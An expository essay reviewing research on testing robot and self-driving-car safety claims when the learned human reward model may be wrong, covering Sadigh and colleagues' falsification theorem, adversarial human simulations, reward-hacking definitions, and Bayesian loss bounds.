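To test a self-driving car against the worst a nearby driver might reasonably do, testers need to define "reasonably". Sadigh and colleagues count an action as reasonable if the driver would take it if her true reward function were within a distance δ of the one the car has learned, and they search those actions for ones that lead to a collision. They use the reward function to predict the driver's actions, not to evaluate the car's.

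### How the car plans around the driver

In the main scenario, a white self-driving car tries to move into a lane where a person is driving an orange car. The simulation tracks each car's position, heading and speed, and each car can steer and accelerate. The white car plans a fixed number of time steps ahead. For each candidate plan, it computes the driver's best response under the learned reward, then picks the plan that scores best for itself given that response. According to the learned reward, the driver cares about her own safety, so the white car predicts that she will also avoid a collision and begins to change lanes.

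The planner comes from an earlier project. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that cars which predict other drivers' movements and stay out of their way tend to drive defensively, and that a car should consider how its own actions affect other drivers. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh gives the example of a car that nudges into the next lane so that the cars there slow down. Her user studies suggest that such cars can change lanes and negotiate intersections safely and efficiently. But the accuracy of the learned reward matters more for these cars than for one that keeps well clear of everyone, because they may pull in front of a driver and depend on her braking.

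The learned reward is a weighted sum of five features: distance to the edges of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, heading, speed, and distance to other vehicles. It uses bell-shaped functions of the distances, so a change in distance matters a lot close to another car and hardly at all far away. The weights come from inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations, which Sadigh collects in a driving simulator. This method selects the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, assuming that a driver chooses a sequence of actions u with probability proportional to exp(L(u)), where L(u) is the total learned reward over the planning horizon.

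Sadigh and colleagues give two reasons why L will be wrong. The true reward may have a different form, for instance because the designers left out a feature that drivers care about. The demonstrations may also come from a group of people whose preferences differ from those of the particular driver the car meets. Collecting more demonstrations from the same group would fix neither problem.

They therefore put no restriction on the form of the true reward, T, and limit only its distance from L. For every sequence of human actions, every plan of the car and every starting state, the two totals must satisfy

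|L(u) − T(u)| < δ

The limit applies to the score of a whole trajectory, not to the five weights, and T does not have to be a weighted sum.

### From a search over rewards to a search over actions

Let C(u) be the car's own reward when it follows its plan and the driver does u. It includes a heavy penalty around the other vehicle, and Sadigh and colleagues treat a negative total as a collision. Their falsification problem is:

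The problem is to find the sequence u that minimizes C(u), where u must be the best sequence under some reward function T within δ of L.

If the minimum is negative, the car's safety claim fails and T is a falsifying reward. A computer can't solve the problem in this form, because T can be any function within the limit and so has a separate unknown value for each of infinitely many action sequences. Checking even one candidate also requires solving the driver's maximisation problem under it.

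Theorem 1 of the study eliminates T. If u* is the driver's best sequence under the learned reward, then

some T within δ of L makes u the best sequence exactly when L(u) > L(u*) − 2δ

So the tester can forget about alternative rewards and ask only how much learned reward the driver would give up by doing u. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the driver has three options as the white car moves over:

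| Driver's action | Learned reward L | Car's reward C |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| Hold speed | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Speed up | 0.70 | −0.2 |

The white car predicts that the other driver will brake. With δ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.80, so she might also hold her speed, in which case the white car gets a reward of 0.3 and there is no collision. With δ = 0.16, the cut-off drops to 0.68. Speeding up now meets the cut-off too, and if she does that, the cars collide.

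The proof has two directions. First suppose that u is the best sequence under some T within δ of L. The learned score of u is less than δ below its true score, so L(u) > T(u) − δ. Because u is best under T, T(u) is at least T(u*). And the true score of u* is less than δ below its learned score, so T(u*) > L(u*) − δ. Together,

L(u) > T(u) − δ ≥ T(u*) − δ > L(u*) − 2δ

The factor of 2 appears because L can be wrong about both sequences at once, too low for the one the driver takes and too high for the one the car expects.

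For the other direction, suppose that u passes the cut-off. Sadigh and colleagues build a reward function that makes it optimal. They add δ to the learned reward of u and subtract δ from the learned reward of every other sequence v:

T(u) = L(u) + δ

T(v) = L(v) − δ

Since L(u) > L(u*) − 2δ, the new score of u is above L(u*) − δ. Every other sequence scores at most L(u*) − δ, because no L(v) exceeds L(u*). In the example with δ = 0.16, the score for speeding up rises from 0.70 to 0.86, while braking falls from 1.00 to 0.84 and holding speed falls to 0.74, so a driver with these preferences speeds up.

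The published proof contains a small error, since the constructed reward lies exactly δ from L and the definition requires less than δ. An easy fix is to add and subtract a slightly smaller number instead of δ. The gap between L(u*) and L(u) is strictly smaller than 2δ, so any number between half the gap and δ works. In the example, that is any number between 0.15 and 0.16.

The repaired theorem also implies that making a given sequence optimal requires a reward that is just over half that sequence's gap away from the learned reward. The smallest δ that permits a collision is therefore half the difference in learned reward between the driver's best sequence and her best colliding one.

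With T eliminated, the only unknowns are the driver's steering and acceleration at each time step. L is a known formula, and L(u*) is a constant that the tester computes once. Ipopt, a standard solver for smooth optimisation problems, took an average of 0.25 seconds per problem on an ordinary processor. The method does not use the planner's internals, because the car's plan enters only as a fixed list of actions. Sadigh and colleagues point out that the list could also come from a neural network.

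Searching over the five weights instead would require solving the driver's maximisation again for each new set of weights. It would also miss every driver whose reward is not a weighted sum of those five features.

### A driver who wants one exact trajectory

The reward function built in the proof gives a bonus to one exact sequence of steering and acceleration, but none to a sequence that differs from it by a thousandth of a degree at one moment, and nobody has preferences like that. If the plausible set contains only rewards that a person might hold, it excludes this function, and a collision found this way still needs a falsifying reward.

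This objection applies to collisions that the method finds, but not to an exhaustive search that finds none. Only the second direction of the proof uses the spike. The first direction holds for any T within δ, so anything a plausible driver within that distance would do passes the cut-off. Restricting the set to smoother rewards can only remove sequences from the list. The theorem therefore gives a cautious test, which probably also lets through many sequences that no plausible driver within δ would produce.

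A tester who finds a collision should look for a more ordinary reward that produces it. One way is to treat the colliding trajectory as a demonstration, refit the five weights to it, and check whether the driver still crashes and how far the new reward is from the old one. If no reasonable weights come close to reproducing the collision, it may be an artefact of allowing any function as the reward. The five features may also be too few, which is one of the errors that δ was meant to cover. Sadigh and colleagues do not take this step, so we don't know what sort of person would drive like their colliding driver.

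### Estimating the distance from comparisons

The theorem takes δ as given. To estimate it, Sadigh and colleagues show a person two trajectories, A and B, and ask which she prefers. Define the error on a trajectory as its true reward minus its learned reward. If she prefers A, then

error on A − error on B > L(B) − L(A)

and if she prefers B, the inequality points the other way. The right-hand side is a known number, so every answer places an unknown error difference above or below a known threshold. Suppose the learned reward rates A higher than B by 0.3 and she prefers B anyway. Then the errors on the two trajectories must differ by more than 0.3. If she agrees with the learned reward, the answer only rules out a large error in one direction.

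The method estimates the distribution of the error difference from M such answers. It sorts the answers by threshold and assigns each threshold a probability that the difference lies below it. It chooses the probabilities that make the observed answers most likely, under the constraint that they can't decrease as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose five answers have thresholds of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the error differences fall above, below, above, below and below them, respectively. Estimating the probability of "below" from each answer separately gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, but the drop from 1 to 0 is impossible because the probability cannot decrease as the threshold rises. The best solution pools the second and third answers and gives both the fraction of "below" answers in the pool, which results in 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1.

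Sadigh and colleagues find the pools with a drawing. They start at the origin and move one step right for each "above" and one step up for each "below". They then take the lower edge of the path's convex hull, which is the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the path. Each straight piece of the string is one pool, and its steepness gives the probability. Sorting takes time proportional to M log M and everything else takes time proportional to M, so the method would work for very large surveys, although a much slower one would also have been fine for the 100 questions they asked.

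The last step is to choose 2δ large enough that the error difference for a random pair of trajectories rarely exceeds it.

The estimate assumes that the person answers consistently and that her stated preferences match the reward she acts on when driving. It also assumes that the errors on A and B are independent draws from the same distribution. That is hard to believe for similar trajectories, since a reward that overrates one close pass will overrate another that is almost the same. Sadigh and colleagues also assume symmetry to recover the distribution of a single error from the distribution of differences. Under that assumption, for example, a single error has half the variance of a difference. But they note that the theorem doesn't need this step, because it still holds if the limit of 2δ applies directly to the error difference between any two trajectories, which the comparisons measure.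 This version is also unaffected by adding a constant to every reward, as it should be.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem requires the limit to hold for every pair of trajectories, while the estimate only covers most random pairs. The first half of the proof uses just one pair, the sequence the driver really prefers and the sequence the car expects, but the stated probability doesn't apply to that pair because it isn't random. The driver picks the sequence with the highest true reward from among many, so it is more likely to be one that the learned reward underrates. The error on this pair will therefore tend to be larger than the error on trajectories that someone picked for a questionnaire.

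One reason for including δ was that drivers differ. But Sadigh and colleagues describe the answers as coming from "the human", in the singular, and one person's answers do not measure how much people vary.

### Two collisions

Sadigh and colleagues ran the search on the lane change and on a second scenario in which the white car crosses an intersection as a human driver approaches. In both scenarios, the cars pass safely if the driver follows the learned reward exactly. They then raised δ and recorded the lowest reward the car received.

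| | Lane change | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier or closer pass, no collision | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.015 |
| Collision in the trajectory they display | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.05 |
| Threshold at which collisions begin | δ = 0.11 | δ = 0.025 |
| Result at the estimated δ = 0.1 | No collision found | Collision |

They chose δ = 0.1 based on the 100 comparisons. This is four times the threshold for the intersection, so the claim that the car crosses safely is falsified. It is just below the threshold for the lane change, so the safety claim for that maneuver is not falsified.

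How reassuring the lane change is depends on the confidence in the limit δ = 0.1, which the paper states ambiguously. It defines ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence level, but then reports δ = 0.1 "for confidence level of ε = 0.74". By that definition, ε = 0.74 would mean a confidence of only 26%. The intended confidence is more likely 74%, which still leaves about one random pair in four with an error above the limit.

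Neither reading supports the lane-change claim very well. Suppose the error differences follow a bell curve centred on zero. If 74% of them are within 0.2, then about 78% are within 0.22, where lane-change collisions begin. At the conventional 95% level, δ would have to be about 0.17, and the lane-change claim would fail too. On the 26% reading, δ would have to be about 0.6 at that level. Which of the two claims holds therefore depends on the confidence level, and 74% is low for a claim about collisions.

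The intersection result is much less sensitive to this choice. It would stand even if the true error were half the estimate.

The numbers 0.11 and 0.025 have no natural unit, but the rule used to fit the learned reward gives them a meaning. It makes the probability of a sequence proportional to exp(L(u)), so a sequence that scores 2δ below the best one is exp(−2δ) times as likely. At the lane-change threshold that is about 80%, and at the intersection threshold about 95%. In other words, if the scale of the reward is the same in fitting and in testing, the model learned from demonstrations already treats the colliding sequence at the intersection as almost as likely as the sequence the car relies on. No alternative reward is needed to see the danger. The planner creates the problem by keeping only the driver's single best response and discarding the randomness that the fitting rule assumed.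 (These figures compare two exact sequences. The overall chance of a crash also depends on how many sequences lead to one.)

This reading partly answers the objection about the spike. Even if no driver has preferences that match the constructed reward, an ordinary driver who follows the learned reward imperfectly could do the same thing.

### What a threshold establishes

The search shows that some reward function about 0.11 away from the learned one leads to a collision in the lane change. Sadigh and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the car fails for any human model at least 0.11 away. For example, adding 1 to the learned reward of every trajectory gives a function at a distance of 1, but a driver who maximises it behaves exactly as the car expects. A driver who cares more about avoiding collisions than the learned reward implies may have a reward function just as far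 away and be even safer to drive next to.

The threshold also doesn't prove that every reward closer than 0.11 is harmless. That would follow from the theorem if the solver always found the worst sequence that passes the cut-off. But Ipopt adjusts a starting guess only until no small change makes it worse for the car, so it can miss a worse sequence elsewhere. Sadigh and colleagues suspect that this happened at the intersection, where the curve of the car's reward against δ has bumps.

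Their suspicion must be right if those bumps include any rise. As δ grows, more sequences pass the cut-off and none drop out, so the true minimum cannot rise. Wherever the plotted reward goes up, the solver has missed a sequence it had already found at a smaller δ. A tester could remove the rises with almost no extra computation by starting each search from the worst sequence found so far, but this would not reveal a collision that all the searches had missed. The true thresholds may therefore be lower than 0.11 and 0.025. Even a small drop would matter for the lane change, because the estimated δ is only 0.01 below the reported threshold.

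The word "verifying" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The theorem is exact, and with a solver guaranteed to find the global minimum, the method could verify a given plan from a given starting state. With a local solver, it can only falsify safety claims. Sadigh and colleagues also tested only one starting position per scenario, but this is a limit of the experiment more than of the method. At a quarter of a second per search, testing 10,000 starting positions would take about 42 minutes.

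### A car that can't react

In the search, the driver responds to the car's entire plan, and the car carries out that plan whatever she does. The real controller would execute one step, observe her, and plan again. If she sped up when the car had predicted she would brake, the car might detect this in time to return to its lane. The collisions therefore refute only the claim that the plan is safe over one planning horizon. Showing that the replanning policy also crashes would require another test.

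Replanning does not necessarily help, because a car that still uses the learned reward will keep predicting that the driver will give way. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* proposes a remedy.

The robot in this 2018 paper starts with a learned model of what a person wants and continually estimates how reliable the model's predictions are.

In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that discards human actions that are too improbable under its current beliefs, treats the rest as equally possible, and plans a path that avoids every place the person could then reach. In one example, the robot believes a person is walking to one of two goals, but she is walking straight between them, and an ordinary probabilistic predictor can assign high probability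 to the wrong paths. The robot's rule is similar to the cut-off in Theorem 1, which also keeps every action that scores well enough and ignores the differences among them. But Bansal and colleagues apply their cut-off at each moment, update it as the person moves, and use it to choose a plan rather than to look for failures in a finished one.

A search can also test whether a robot learns fast enough to avoid a collision. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) computes the human behaviours that teach a robot the person's goal most quickly and most slowly. In the slow case, a pedestrian in a living room zigzags so that the robot stays unsure which of two destinations is the goal. If the robot waits longer between replans than the shortest possible learning time, it can't react soon enough to behaviour that its model did not include. For the lane change, one would want to compare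 the shortest learning time with the time left before the cars touch.

Theorem 1 would still hold if the car could react to the human. Its proof uses only the learned score of each human action sequence, and one could compute that score with the car replanning at every step. But the search would no longer be fast, because each trial sequence would require running the planner many times.

### Later searches for a dangerous person

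In the closest later work, *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) let the robot and the person react to each other. They study a simulated robot that scratches a person's itch without knowing in advance where it is. They search for a human policy, rather than a fixed sequence of actions, that makes the robot's reward as low as possible while staying close to normal human behaviour. A neural network measures this closeness by learning to tell the adversarial person's movements from normal ones.

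They do not claim to know how much deviation to allow. Instead, they train many adversarial people, each of whom maximises

−(robot's reward) − λ × (difference from normal behaviour)

with a different value of λ. At λ = 0 the person simply sabotages the robot, and at very large values she behaves normally. Plotting how badly the robot does against how natural each person's movements look gives a curve, and a smaller area under it indicates a more robust robot. Robots that the researchers had trained for robustness scored better on this measure, but the search still found natural-looking movements that made them fail. In a user study that included an expert who tried to make the robot fail, He and colleagues report that their method found failures more effectively than manual effort did.

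Their main argument, which applies directly to the driving thresholds, is that a robot may fail under a tiny adversarial change that no person would make, yet cope with large changes that people make all the time. If so, a threshold as low as 0.025 could reflect a strange trajectory rather than a dangerous intersection. Requiring the movements to look human addresses this problem better than a limit on reward does. But their experiments took the standard for "human" from a simulated person, so the test inherits any errors in that simulation. The method also returns behavior rather than a preference that would explain it, so a tester who wants a falsifying reward would still have to infer one.

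Research on self-driving cars has explored similar ideas. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) trains a simulated driver who gains a point for hitting the car under test, loses one for hitting anyone else, and earns a further reward for staying close to a learned model of human driving. The penalty for other crashes discourages the driver from causing a pile-up. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives its adversarial driver a model of how people perceive risk and tests it in a scenario where one car cuts in front of another.

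A tester can also skip the search and pick the alternative people by hand. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) tests a robot with a stubborn person, whom it cannot influence, and with a contrary one, who always chooses the goal the robot seems to be heading for. The robot did about as well with the stubborn person as with the kind of person it had trained on, but it collided more often with the contrary one. According to the researchers, this is because its prediction model gave some probability to stubborn behaviour, while the contrary person sometimes did the opposite of what the training data contained. So the direction in which a person departs from the model can matter as much as the distance, which is all that δ measures.

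## Which alternative rewards count as plausible

If a tester may use any reward function at all, nearly every safety claim is false. Take the policy under test, π, and any rival that behaves differently. Let F(π) list how often π takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted as usual. If rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, the expected return of π is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Now choose

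R = F(rival) − F(π)

This reward is positive for whatever the rival does more often than π and negative for whatever it does less often. The rival's return exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences in frequency, which is always positive, so π has a loss. If nothing fixes the scale of the reward, the tester can multiply R until the loss exceeds any limit. The same construction works against good and bad policies alike, so the refutation gives no information about either. This triviality problem is why the plausible set needs a boundary.

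*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that hardly any rewards could replace the learned one without doing harm, so a boundary drawn around such rewards would exclude nearly every alternative. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If every stochastic policy is available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

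If policies can remember the past, two rewards A and B that are not hackable must rank all policies identically, provided neither rates all policies equally. Under these conditions, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A robot can mix these two by tossing a biased coin at the start and following whichever policy comes up. Suppose some other policy is worth as much under A as a mixture that picks the best policy 30% of the time, and as much under B as a 50% mixture. The 40% mixture is then better than that policy under A but worse under B, which contradicts the assumption that A and B are not hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so A and B give the same ranking.

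Restricting the policies changes this result only if the restriction is severe. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, isn't enough, because both groups still contain small variations in every direction. With a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones, every reward function has at least one harmless substitute that ranks the policies differently. One can find it by gradually changing the reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places.

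Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each room at 1, but the robot's reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot cannot randomise over which rooms to clean, this omission is harmless, because the robot's reward and the owner's values never rank two plans in opposite orders. If the reward also leaves out the bedroom, the robot prefers cleaning only the attic to cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values twice as much. If the robot can randomise, leaving out only the kitchen also causes a conflict. The robot then prefers cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise to always cleaning only the kitchen, and the owner prefers the reverse.

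The theorem does not prove that all alternative rewards are dangerous, because it counts any disagreement about any two policies, however slight, whereas a safety claim concerns one policy and tolerates a loss of up to ε. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and suggest ignoring small differences. Limiting the policies to a finite list doesn't solve the triviality problem, since the reward R above needs only two policies. The restriction has to apply to the rewards and be based on evidence about people.

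### Distance from the learned reward

The driving study's limit on the distance from the learned reward L was

|L(u) − r(u)| < δ for every trajectory u

Counting every reward within δ of the learned reward as plausible includes the reward that favours one exact trajectory and excludes real people whose preferences are further than δ from the learned ones. The resulting set also depends heavily on which reward was learned. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence and then treat it as the true one.

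In the two-weight car example, the passenger's answer left every w1 from 1/3 to 1 possible, and the developers had learned 0.5. To cover all these values from 0.5, the distance limit on w1 must be 0.5, which also brings back every value she ruled out. A limit of 1/3 around 2/3 covers the same values without bringing back any that she ruled out. When the task is to output a single reward, Lazzati and Metelli recommend this kind of centre, the reward whose largest distance to any reward in the set that fits the evidence is as small as possible. In more complicated cases, the centre can lie outside that set, so the best single guess may contradict some of the evidence.

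### Agreement with every answer

A tester can do without a centre and keep exactly the rewards that agree with all the evidence. If a person has preferred trajectory A to trajectory B, the condition is

r(A) ≥ r(B)

and each further answer adds a condition of the same form. A demonstration adds the condition that the demonstrator's expected return under r is at most t below the best possible, where t is the amount of clumsiness the tester allows for.

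The set of rewards that agree with the evidence can remain very wide. In a simulation by Lazzati and Metelli, Alice values three kinds of item on a three-lane road: balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The learner receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all truthful. It must estimate how much more Alice values a policy that always steers right than one that always steers left. The true difference is 0.39, but the rewards that agree with all six pieces of evidence give every difference from −0.62 to 1.02.

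So the claim "Alice prefers the policy that steers right" is true, but a tester who uses this plausible set will falsify it, because under some reward that fits everything she has revealed, she prefers steering left by 0.62. The tester is still right that the evidence doesn't settle which policy she prefers. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm reports the midpoint of the range, 0.2, which could be wrong by up to 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set instead could give an error of up to 1.64.

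For questions like this one, finding the extremes is a convex problem, so it has no misleading local optima. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data and computing steps, their algorithm very probably finds the worst possible error to within any chosen accuracy. Failing to find a falsifying reward this way would therefore be close to a proof that none exists, which was not true of the local search in the driving study.

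Agreement with the answers wrongly admits preferences that nobody has asked about and nobody holds. Leaving out the true reward is a worse failure, and a single mistaken answer can cause it. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* shows that after one false answer the true reward is gone for good, because later answers can only shrink the set. The remedy it proposes is to count votes. The learner collects answers in batches of N, and V(r) is the number of answers in a batch with which r agrees. It keeps r if

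V(r) ≥ N − ⌈γN⌉

where γ is the largest share of false answers that the tester wants to allow for, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 10 answers and γ = 20%, a reward stays if it agrees with at least 8 of them. The true reward disagrees only with false answers, so it survives as long as no batch contains more than two.

This was tested on simulated bodies that learn to move from comparisons. A program played the human and answered according to a known reward, but some of its answers were flipped. The table gives the average score over five runs, measured by that known reward. The standard method is the reward-learning part of PEBBLE, an earlier system that learns from preferences.

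| Task | Controller given the true reward | Standard method, 0% → 30% false | Batch cutting, 0% → 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 → 42.8 | 137.8 → 111.3 |
| Walking | 472.9 | 444.4 → 277.0 | 459.4 → 417.2 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210.1 | 107.0 → 69.3 | 134.7 → 106.5 |

Batch cutting clearly works better when some answers are false. But the scores measure how well the bodies moved, not whether the true reward stayed in the set. The researchers also set γ to the actual rate of false answers, which nobody would know in practice. Guessing too high may not matter much, since on the walking task γ = 30% worked about as well as the correct 20%, while γ = 0 gave much worse results.

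Real mistakes are also spread unevenly across batches. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being false, a batch of 10 contains more than two false answers about 32% of the time. With γ = 20%, the true reward would then have only a 2% chance of remaining plausible after ten batches. With γ = 30%, the chance is 28%. If the tester instead pooled all 100 answers into one batch with γ = 30%, the true reward would remain plausible more than 99% of the time. The guarantee therefore depends on batch size as well as γ, even though batch size made little difference to the scores in the experiments.

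Voting has a drawback even when the mistakes are evenly spread. A reward that agrees with 80% of the answers may disagree with every answer about pedestrians, if only a fifth of the questions concerned them. The rule treats disagreement caused by a passenger's random slips the same as disagreement caused by a reward that is wrong about one important subject.

### Probability given the evidence

Another option is to assign each reward a probability instead of including it in the set or excluding it. Brown and Niekum developed their value-at-risk bound this way. They compared it with a worst-case bound, which has the triviality problem because it doesn't use the demonstration to rule out any reward.

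For the worst-case bound, let μ* be the demonstrator's expected feature totals and μ(π) those of the tested policy. The loss against the demonstrator is the weighted sum of the differences between them. Since the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, the worst reward spends all its weight on the feature with the largest difference:

worst-case bound = the largest of |μ*ᵢ − μᵢ(π)| over all features i

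For example, if the differences are 0.5, −2 and 1.2, the worst reward has a weight of −1 on the second feature and zero on the others, which gives a loss of 2. The bound holds only if the demonstrator acts optimally and the estimates of the demonstrator's totals are accurate.

The alternative uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a reward R after seeing the demonstrations D, called its posterior probability, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of D under R:

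P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(D | R)

To calculate the last factor, Brown and Niekum assume that the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and c measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c grows the demonstrator's actions approach optimal.

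The method samples N rewards from the posterior by walking randomly through the space of weights in a way that visits each region in proportion to its probability. It then sorts the losses of π under these rewards and takes the one at position k as the bound. If α is the chosen quantile, such as 95%, the obvious choice for k would be αN. But a sample can by chance contain too few bad rewards, so Brown and Niekum move further up the list:

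k = ⌈αN + z·√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 samples and α = 95%, this gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, or 961 after rounding up. The bound is the 961st smallest loss, and 39 of the sampled rewards have a loss at least as large. The formula treats the samples as independent. Successive steps of a random walk resemble one another, so the actual confidence is lower unless the tester leaves enough steps between samples.

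Brown and Niekum tested the bounds on 200 random grid worlds in which the learner had to infer the cost of different terrains from perfect demonstrations. The worst-case bound was never below the true loss, but it was loose. Across a range of policies, the value-at-risk bounds were often four times tighter and still highly accurate. The researchers also compared them with an earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire, using policies from a well-known learning algorithm:

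| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. In the highway task, where the worst-case bound ranked the only safe policy last, the reward had six features, five for the lanes and one for collisions. A car is in some lane at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its lane totals add up to 10. The lane totals of a policy and the demonstrator can therefore differ widely. The difference was 5.51 for the safe policy, because it kept to the right while the demonstrator wandered.

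These are good results for a demonstrator who fits the model. In the grid worlds, Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards at random from the same range as the prior. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, settings of c above 1 and up to 10 were accurate, while c = 50 was too high. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so a tester who did the same with a slightly careless expert could easily get a false assurance.

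The two-weight example shows how much depends on c. Suppose every w1 from 0 to 1 is equally probable before the passenger answers, and her one answer follows the Bradley-Terry rule with her reward multiplied by c. The developers' amended claim was that the loss against the cautious rival is at most 0.5 with 95% probability.

| Assumed reliability of the passenger | Probability that the loss exceeds 0.5 | Loss not exceeded with 95% probability |
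|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 23% | 2.29 |
| c = 10 | 5.6% | 0.54 |
| Never makes a mistake | 3.6% | 0.43 |

The amended claim is true only if she is almost infallible.

A posterior under this rule rarely gives any reward exactly zero probability, so the tester has to choose a cut-off for plausibility, for instance by keeping the most probable rewards that together hold 95% of the probability. The resulting set wrongly includes any reward that the prior favours and the evidence doesn't contradict, and it leaves out rare preferences that some people really hold. It is still much more informative than a single best guess. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a demonstrated route shows that red cells are worse than white ones, but not how much worse. Under the most probable reward, red is only slightly worse, so the policy based on it takes a greater risk. A policy that they adjusted to lower its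 99% value at risk avoids red, because red is very bad under some plausible rewards.

### Behaviour that looks human

When the person is an agent rather than a judge, the tester can ask whether a person would behave that way, and leave the reward behind the behaviour open. In their study of the itch-scratching robot, He and colleagues allow a human policy π′ if

D(π′ ‖ π_H) ≤ δ

where π_H is normal human behaviour and D is their neural network's estimate of how different the resulting movements are.

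They plot each of their adversarial people as a point instead of fixing δ. The horizontal position is naturalness, the share of movements that the network wrongly classifies as normal, and the vertical position is how badly the robot does, on a scale from 0 to 1. The natural-adversarial frontier joins the points that no other point beats on both measures. As the penalty for unnatural movement rises, the behaviour often becomes more natural in sudden jumps, so the algorithm trains extra people where the largest jump occurred. They found many failures at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8 for a robot that succeeded nearly every time with its training partner.

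The area under the frontier, which is smaller for more robust robots, was 0.630 for the standard robot. One existing robust training method lowered the area to 0.584, but also lowered the success rate with an ordinary partner from 100% to 83%. Another raised the area to 0.668, although He and colleagues write that the existing methods improved on the standard robot. Further training on the failures they had found lowered the area to 0.473 and kept the success rate at 100%. This result is encouraging, but the extra training used the same kind of failure that the score measures.

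In the user study, eight newcomers used the robot in virtual reality, and one of the authors, an expert, tried to make it fail. All of their movements fell below the frontier, so the search had found a worse case at every level of naturalness. Another 15 people compared movements that the network rated as equally natural and saw no large difference between them. These checks support the naturalness measure for the robots tested, though eight newcomers can't represent everyone who might need such a robot.

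This criterion wrongly admits odd sequences of ordinary poses, because the network judges each moment separately. It also excludes people who move differently from the simulated person that supplied the examples, and these may be the people who matter most for an assistive robot. It can't be applied to claims about a passenger's satisfaction, because a passenger who only judges the ride produces no behaviour to compare. But it has one advantage over the criteria that work from answers and demonstrations: it needs no theory of how preferences lead to choices.

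### A wrong theory of how people choose

If the tester's theory of how a person chooses is wrong, the tester can exclude the true reward even when the person made no slips and the calculations are correct. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person in a grid world who looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to a reward at the bottom because she doesn't see the one at the top. Under the usual assumption that better actions are more probable, her route is likely only if the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one. A learner who makes this assumption will rule out a far larger top reward, even though that may be the truth. In the study's simulations, wrongly assuming this kind of rationality did much more damage than irrationality the learner knew about.

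No theory of human choice is exact, and in the worst case even a small error in the theory can make the inferred reward very wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and any assumed model of the person. There could always be a person whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

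The construction resembles the spike in the driving theorem. Hong and colleagues imagine a person who has an extreme preference for the exact actions in the data and otherwise behaves as the model predicts. Because this preference covers only a tiny range of actions, it barely changes the overall probabilities. But the data consist entirely of those actions, so the inference is completely wrong. They consider such a person unlikely, which seems right.

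Their main reply is a second theorem, which excludes such cases by assuming that the choice model is strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of any given choice, plotted against the reward's parameters, has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount κ. The theorem then limits the average squared error in the parameters:

average squared error ≤ (2/κ) × divergence

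The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the states she visits.

The argument is simplest with unlimited data. The fit of a reward is the average log-probability that the model gives to the person's choices under that reward. No reward can fit better than the person's real choice probabilities, and the true reward fits worse than they do by exactly the divergence. The inferred reward, which has the best fit, can therefore fit better than the true reward by at most the divergence. Log-concavity means that a reward at a distance d from the inferred reward fits worse by at least (κ/2)·d². For the true reward, these two bounds together give d² ≤ (2/κ) × divergence.

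This version needs log-concavity only for the model that the tester has chosen, and the tester can check that. Hong and colleagues assume it for the person too. (Their published proof also drops a term as if it were a divergence, which it isn't, because it averages over the wrong actions. The argument above avoids that step.)

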